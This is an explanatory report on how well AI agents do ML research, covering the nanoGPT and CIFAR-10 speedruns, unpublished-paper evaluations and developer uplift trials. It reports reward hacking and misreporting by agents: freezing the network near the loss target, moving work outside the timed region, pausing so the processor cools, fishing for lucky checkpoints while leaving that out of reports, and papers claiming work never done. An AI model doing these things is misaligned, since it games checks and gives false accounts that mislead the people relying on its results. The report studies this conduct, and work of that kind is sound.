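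METR's uncertainty about the correction alone implies a range of roughly $1,600 to $3,900. The true cost could be higher, because one contestant also reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. METR also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and the contestants' processor costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

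METR draws the human line straight because the cost per 1% seems to have stayed about the same while contestants cut the time from three minutes to one and a half. Early records were much cheaper, at around $200 per 1%, since contestants mostly borrowed techniques that other researchers had already developed.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each. The models started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

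Starting from an older record would have made the test easier to pass from memory. In earlier runs that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results. When it asked the models in the main test about records after number 78, none could describe any.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster (roughly 0.9 seconds), and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster (roughly 1.3 seconds). METR puts the expenditure horizon at $2,300 for GPT-5.5, equivalent to about 15 hours of human work, and at $3,300 for Opus 4.8, equivalent to about 22 hours.

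Dividing an agent's horizon by $2,500 gives its percentage improvement at the crossing, which is 0.92% for GPT-5.5 and 1.32% for Opus 4.8, so both agents had found most of their improvements by then. People would be expected to achieve a 4% improvement with the full $10,000.

The agents ran many wasteful experiments, but a more efficient harness wouldn't raise the horizons much unless it also helped the agents find more improvements. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its whole 1.5% improvement for free, its horizon couldn't have been higher than $3,750, because people could have matched the improvement for that amount.

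The assumed cost of human work has a much larger effect, as METR's alternative estimates show. Each improvement in the table is the horizon divided by what it costs humans to achieve a 1% improvement.

| Human cost of 1% | GPT-5.5's horizon | Improvement by then | Opus 4.8's horizon | Improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | 0.16% | $120 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | 0.92% | $3,300 | 1.32% |
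| $10,000 | $9,400 | 0.94% | $14,400 | 1.44% |

If each 1% improvement by people costs only $1,000, people overtake the agents almost immediately. If it costs $10,000, the horizons are about four times the main estimates, although the agents have barely improved the code any further. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found no further improvements.

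METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the agents' improvements, and the maintainer judged roughly 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the shared code. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the improvement was about 0.9% for Opus 4.8, which people could match for $2,250, and about 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people could match for $1,250.

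The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by examining how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's best idea was to spend a larger share of training on the final stage, in which the model sees longer passages, so that training finished about 60 steps sooner. The maintainer described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs". One rejected idea, from GPT-5.5, was to freeze part of the network when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR regards this as a kind of reward hacking because it is fitted to this contest's exact target.

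### False gains from noise

Training time and loss vary slightly between runs of the same code, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best score is likely to keep a lucky one.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. Suppose that none was actually faster than the original, and that each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best measurement would still show a gain of about 0.9%, nearly as large as GPT-5.5's real improvement. This is only an illustration, but an agent can seem to make steady progress in this way without achieving anything.

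METR had told the agents to test promising versions eight times and average the results. The raw scores were still too high, so after the runs METR tested each claimed improvement again at least 40 times. A version that had scored well only by chance would have no advantage in the new tests. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely in these tests.

A team that uses an agent to improve its own training code would have to pay for similar checks. Otherwise it could spend $10,000 and adopt a more complicated program that is no faster.

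### Why agents stall

Even if Opus 4.8 beats human labour with a budget of $1,000, a team can't stay ahead by repeatedly running it for $1,000 at a time. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a cheap robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach, while people pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

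In their simplest model, the share of apples left on the tree is:

**apples left = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)**

λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach. H and A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and h and a are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. Spending on people reduces both terms, while spending on the agent reduces only the first.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples. For each $1,000, its picking rate is 1 and the people's rate is 0.1.

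| Spent | Agent alone picks | People alone pick |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,800 | 30% | 49% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. Spending another $3,400 on people adds about 20 percentage points, while spending it on the agent adds only one, because the agent has nearly run out of apples it can reach.

The best plan is to use the agent first and switch to people before reaching the horizon. In the example, the agent is the better buy for the first $1,350, and it picks 22% of the apples for that money. After that, people pick more apples per extra dollar. People would have needed about $2,500 to pick the same 22%, so using the agent first saves roughly $1,150.

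METR calls this amount the cost saving, and says it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does. In the example, the horizon is about three times the cost saving. A team that kept using the agent up to the horizon would save nothing, because people could have picked as many apples for the same money. METR still reports the horizon because it is easier to explain and to estimate from noisy data.

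METR's agents also started from record 78, which already included work by earlier AI systems. Those systems had probably taken some of the improvements that METR's agents could have found. The moderation team's training script has had no such work done on it, so an agent would probably find more to improve there for the same money. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty guessed that agents could do optimization work worth between a week and a month of professional effort. METR's later result of 22 hours is well below that, perhaps partly because of the earlier work by AI systems.

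The model leaves out some ways people and agents can help each other. For instance, a human discovery may create new opportunities for an agent, and people may work faster with an agent's help. The model also treats the search as random, although engineers can choose where to look. But it fits the flattening curves in METR's test, and it implies that a better AI model could suddenly find improvements that older ones had missed.

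### A record that only Fable 5 could beat

Something similar happened in July 2026, when researchers gave Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the CIFAR-10 speedrun. Contestants in this speedrun train a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, and the network has to reach 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100 processor. Each model had five attempts without internet access and could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

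The existing record, set by the AI company Hiverge, was 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat it. Fable 5 reduced it to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, by training first on shrunken images, which take less time to process, and then on full-sized ones. This method is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had published it for this one. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered it but didn't try it, and Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that the fastest earlier programs already used it.

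Fable 5's improvement appeared to be 22% before the researchers removed illegitimate gains, which made up most of it. The model had moved some of the work outside the timed part of the program. In its best attempt, it also paused for 60 seconds before training so that the processor could cool down and run faster. In other attempts, it kept resubmitting essentially the same code to try to get a faster machine.

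The CIFAR-10 test has no estimate of human costs, so it can't provide an expenditure horizon, but it suggests that METR's horizons are out of date for the best closed models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### Open-weight models on the speedrun

METR's article names five of its six models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8). All five are closed, and the article discusses no open-weight models. The CIFAR-10 test included no open-weight models.

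An older study did include an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code from each of 19 early records and asked them to match the next record. Without hints, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor any of the three closed models recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. All four did so badly that the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a closed model.

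The best recent evidence comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for AI research, tested 18 models on another version of the speedrun, where the goal is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Contestants can change the optimizer and related settings, but not the network or the data.

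The agents had eight H200 processors and no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the 2,600 needed by the best human entry. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 564 of those 690 steps, or 82% of the gap. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Type | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
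| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Kimi K3 finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and almost level with Opus 5. Fable 5 beat Kimi by 204 steps but ran for more than twice as long. After 24 hours, Fable 5's lead was 115 steps. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that stage, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Kimi's 35-step lead over Sol could easily be luck. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so the final results also depend on which runs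 it chose to continue and for how long.

Kimi K3's result comes from Prime Intellect's harness, Prime Agent. In Moonshot's harness, the model reached 2,974 steps, which would still put it ahead of Opus 4.8 and Sol. In the paper *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in Prime Agent and in other harnesses, and found that the choice of harness made little difference compared with the noise.

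A team replacing a closed model would have to choose carefully among open-weight models. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Sol on MLE-bench Lite, but Prime Intellect lists no valid speedrun record for it.

The models mostly found the same ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference between them to how they dealt with noise. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried earlier ideas after changing other parts of the program.

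These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because nobody has estimated what it costs a person to remove a training step. Fable 5's run used about 1,670 processor-hours, which alone would cost $4,200 to $5,000 even at the H100 prices in the PostTrainBench example. Kimi K3's shorter run would cost $1,700 to $2,100 in processor time.

Agents do much better when they can borrow ideas from people. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on the same version of the contest with access to other contestants' proposals. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps and Opus 4.7 to 2,930, both better than the human record of 2,990 at the time. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5 got down to only 3,234.

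The May agents also had far more computing power, about 14,000 processor-hours between them. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. But when the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the starting program.

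## Research questions whose answers the agents could not look up

If a benchmark has been public for long enough, a model can use people's ideas from its training data as well as from the internet. Researchers can prevent this by choosing a question whose answer nobody has published, or by choosing one whose answer was published after the model's training ended and cutting off internet access.

Open research questions also require two decisions that most benchmarks don't test: what to measure, and whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was poor.

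An expert may need days to grade one answer, so the studies cover few questions. The people who understand a question best have often answered it themselves, which makes them less independent as judges. The questions also become less useful as tests once their answers are public, because new models train on those answers.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

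They used two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference. The first, which they call Personas, is about the characters that language models take on and how far people can control those characters. The second, TabPFN, is about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift happens when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The moderation team would have this problem if the site's slang changed and the filter began to miss new insults.

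Each agent was powered by Claude Opus 4.8 and ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, separate GPU credit, and web access. It could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

The papers' authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
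| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Before the runs, 12 of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept". Their median estimate was 30%.

### Good engineering, poor judgement

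The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent worked out that a system folder was missing and fixed the problem. The researchers had to repair a bug in OpenClaw, and later extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

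The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these ideas after quick tests on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all six within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

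The TabPFN agent's own AI reviewer rejected the draft in every round and pointed out that six failed attempts don't prove that nothing works. Both agents had plenty of warning, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach.

The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budget in the two runs, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

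Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether Opus or OpenClaw had caused the poor results. Sol had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write it up. It did find a real dataset with distribution shift, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But the researchers saw no new contribution in its paper either.

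The design may have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't just report that they had failed. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result.

The human authors also had months to work and far more processor time. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for the speedrun, $3,000 buys 20 hours of an engineer's work. Few engineers could write a good NeurIPS paper in 20 hours, so the scores don't show that the agent did worse than a person would have for the same money. Opus stopped with most of its credit unspent, which suggests that a larger budget wouldn't have helped it much.

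### Reviewers who already had an answer

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had spent months on. They were also coauthors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, one of the five people who ran it, had co-written the TabPFN paper.

Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A poor result for the agents supports their view. They recruited coauthors who disagree with them, and they would like to include people with opposing views on the core team in future.

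Anonymous peer review would be more independent but not necessarily more accurate. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

The rejections are probably right. The agents' AI reviewer, which had no approach of its own to defend, never accepted a draft either. This is weak evidence, because nobody checked whether the reviewer would have accepted a good paper, and one of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts. Why the agents failed is less certain. Some coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became stuck on their first conclusions.

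An expert with no connection to either paper could settle some of this by grading the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invite other experts to judge the agents' work.

### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a score instead of human reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 processor-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a better post-training method. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

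On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, although their logs show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone who relied on the reports would have thought both models had found something useful.

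Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original result, including Fable 5, which Epoch gave the text of the paper in a separate test.

These models had the right idea, or at least access to it, and still couldn't get its full benefit. This complicates the view that agents can do the engineering and lack only the judgement. Implementing a new method also takes judgement, because the first version often fails and the engineer has to work out whether the idea or the code is at fault. In PaperBench, too, agents that wrote plausible code for published experiments rarely reproduced the results.

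One hidden method is a very small sample, and SDPO is a hard one to match. People publish the methods that work, so the comparison leaves out failed human attempts. An engineer with 3,000 processor-hours might not have found anything as good. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't include Fable 5 in their study because Anthropic limits its help with advanced AI research, and those limits may also have hurt its performance in Epoch's test.

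### Five papers with the method removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses more questions but older models. The researchers chose five papers that had won recognition at major AI conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had improved on. An agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to come up with a method that beat the older ones. To check the set-up, the researchers put the original methods back and got close to the published scores.

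An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5%. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which involve applying the method to a different dataset or setting.

The successful attempt also beat the method published in the paper. The task was to identify which parts of a time series, such as a sequence of sensor readings, led a model to its prediction. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

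One success in 15 attempts is 6.7%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. The rate may also differ between papers. If it is a third on the time-series paper and zero on the other four, more attempts would help only with the time-series paper.

Extra attempts would have helped less in the shadow evaluations, because no program scored the papers and the agents were poor judges of what was worth publishing.

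All three models came out in 2025, so newer ones would probably do better, though perhaps partly because they had trained on the five papers.

### Open-weight models on open scientific problems

The results so far in this section all come from closed models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models and six closed ones on 15 unsolved problems. The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who each proposed at least one follow-up to their own work.

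Most of the problems are in fields outside machine learning, such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry, though the researchers classify three as scientific machine learning. The agents could do all the work in code. They received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of everything the new paper had to achieve. They had no time limit and could use the internet. If an agent stopped before its paper was complete, the researchers restarted it up to five times.

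An AI judge checked each of the 135 papers against two sets of conditions. The honesty conditions included whether the paper's numbers matched the logs. The research conditions covered the required files and the scientist's standards for a successful follow-up. A paper had to meet every condition to count as valid, and none did.

On this strict measure, the best closed model adds nothing to the best open-weight one, because both score zero. The percentages of individual conditions met are more informative:

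| Model | Type | Honesty conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers claiming work that the agent never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 98% | 84% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 90% | 80% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 89% | 75% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 67% | 71% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 60% | 67% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 65% | 60% | 9 of 15 |
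| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 57% | 53% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 65% | 52% | 9 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 54% | 44% | 11 of 15 |

Every closed model met more of the research conditions than any open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Sol led Kimi K3 by 22 points, although the two finished one medal apart on the easier Kaggle competitions. Extra running time doesn't seem to close the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours per problem, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and still met fewer conditions. Individual agents also did no better on the problems they spent longer on.

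The models divide differently on honesty. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sol made far fewer false claims than the rest, but the other three closed models made them almost as often as the open-weight models.

The exact gaps may be unreliable. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also came first, and it may have given higher scores to work that resembled its own. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came a close second. Each agent tried each problem only once. Most agents ran in their own developer's harness, but GLM-5.3 had to use a general harness because its developer hadn't released one. Missing records account for many of the failures. Nearly all the papers lacked at least one required file, such as a plan written before the experiments began, but 83 also missed the scientific targets.

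The result for Opus 4.8 seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no deception in the final papers. This may be partly because their agent was told to check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result. Lee and colleagues also fail a paper for a single breach, which may be just a careless mismatch between the text and the code.

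The two studies agree about how agents give up. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 34 of them, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but settled for describing the shortfall or for a weaker solution. Careless checking was even more common, with 58 cases. For instance, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then based its checking program on the same schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

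### What a numerical goal changes

Agents can do far better on research when the goal is to raise a numerical score. Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with a weaker model as its only teacher. The score runs from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers' time would cost about $17,000, assuming eight-hour days at $150 an hour.

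Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 processor-hours to find the best mix of training data for a small model that reads images and text. The agent raised the model's score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's staff had chosen the earlier mix after more than 200,000 processor-hours of experiments. In both projects, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

A company's everyday research tasks probably fall between these projects and a whole paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at OpenAI complete 35% of the everyday research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

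This suggests that if the moderation team wants to know why its filter is missing more abuse, an engineer should probably choose the explanations to test and collect the messages that would distinguish between them, because an agent given the whole question may write a neat report on the wrong explanation. Once the team has a reliable score to improve, an agent may do the rest better than the engineer would.

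The closed model's advantage can shrink when a person has to do part of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a project gains when only part of it speeds up. If engineering takes a share p of the time and an agent does it s times as fast, then:

**new project time = old project time × (1 − p + p / s)**

Suppose a project would take an engineer 20 weeks, half of it spent on engineering. A closed model that does the engineering 100 times as fast would cut the total to 10.1 weeks. An open-weight model that does it ten times as fast would cut the total to 11 weeks. Although the closed model does the engineering ten times as fast as the open-weight model, it would save only 0.9 weeks more.

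The formula holds only if the engineer can trust the agent's results. Twelve of Kimi K3's 15 papers included claims of work the model hadn't done, compared with four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15. A single false result that misled the engineer for two weeks would outweigh the difference in speed.

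## Engineers working with and without AI

Applying Amdahl's law requires a figure for how much faster an engineer works with AI. Engineers' own estimates are unreliable, but a randomised trial measures the speedup directly.

### From task times to a speed-up factor

Suppose the moderation team's engineer has 20 small jobs to do, such as rewriting the script that deletes near-copies. She estimates how long each job would take without AI, then tosses a coin to decide whether she may use AI on it, and records how long it takes. Because the assignment is random, the hard jobs should be spread fairly evenly between the two groups, so a large difference in average time is probably due to the AI.

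If the jobs take 100 minutes on average without AI and 82 with it, AI has cut task time by 18%. The engineer gets through 100/82 = 1.22 times as much work per hour. In general:

**speed-up factor = 1 / (1 + change in task time)**

A reduction counts as a negative change, so halving the time gives a factor of 2. If jobs take 19% longer with AI, the factor is 1/1.19, or 0.84.

With so few jobs, one that drags on for three days could swamp the rest. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reconstructs how METR's trials seem to handle this:

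**log(time taken) = a + b × log(forecast without AI) + c × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not)**

The forecast accounts for much of the difference in size between jobs. The engineer makes it before the coin toss, so the toss can't influence it. Allowing AI multiplies the time by e^c. If c is −0.2, the time is multiplied by 0.82, the same 18% cut as above.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and change) that they had worked on for an average of five years. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

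The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of 38–39%.

The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgement of their own uplift matters more, because many current claims about uplift are also self-estimates.

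### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the rest came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
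| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. They also allow for a substantial benefit, since the returning developers could have been working up to 1.6 times as fast with AI.

METR thinks AI probably helped these developers more than the figures suggest. By late 2025 many of them were used to working with agents, and some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20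 hours without it.

This kind of selection lowers the estimate because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expect AI to help most, and a fair coin toss among the remaining tasks doesn't correct for that. Suppose the moderation team's engineer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 67.5, or by about a third. If she withholds four of the jobs with big savings, the trial covers only six jobs, and AI cuts their total from 60 hours to 51.5, or by 14%.

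Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

TFD's reanalysis suggests how large the bias could be. TFD finds a 6% reduction in task time when it pools both groups. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%. TFD then assumes that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing half resembled the upper end of the data. This raises the overall reduction to 20%, a speedup factor of 1.25. TFD chose these assumptions to favour large effects and gives no margins of error.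 But tasks like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two may be so rare in the data that even these assumptions understate the bias.

METR is now changing the design of its trial. It could pay more for a short, intensive trial, so that fewer developers refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that they can't withhold any. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce how much developers select their tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

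### What engineers report about themselves

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI changed their speed and the value they produced. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

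Speed and value can differ because people take on new work when it becomes cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Even if AI does nothing for the other nine-tenths, the speed-up is:

**0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9**

But without AI, the academic would never have built the website, and it may hardly improve the research. The moderation team would make a similar mistake if it counted an elaborate dashboard of training results as a better filter.

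The value figures may also be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about it makes their answers more accurate, though their work may differ from other people's.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample also wasn't random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

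The respondents say they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a large gain, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. Some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary.

### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of what developers did instead of asking them. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used data from its owner, Microsoft, to work out when each one first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

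Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, produced 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the versions meant for users.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

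Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is ready and publish it. They model each stage as combining the work that arrives from the stage before with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, while a high value would mean that code can easily take the place of that effort. For a single stage in which both count equally, the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is:

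**output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

C is the amount of code, H is the amount of human effort, and both start at 1. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.

If human effort stays the same, an open-weight agent that doubles the amount of code would raise output by 21%, and a closed one that multiplies it by 2.8 would raise output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, a large difference between two models can have little effect on output if people are the bottleneck at the next stage.

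The study was not randomised, so developers chose when to adopt a tool and may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They couldn't observe software quality directly, and they had no data on software that companies build for their own use, which would include a company's training code.

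### Inside OpenAI

AI companies have better access to their own engineers than outside researchers do. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to the 35% mentioned earlier.

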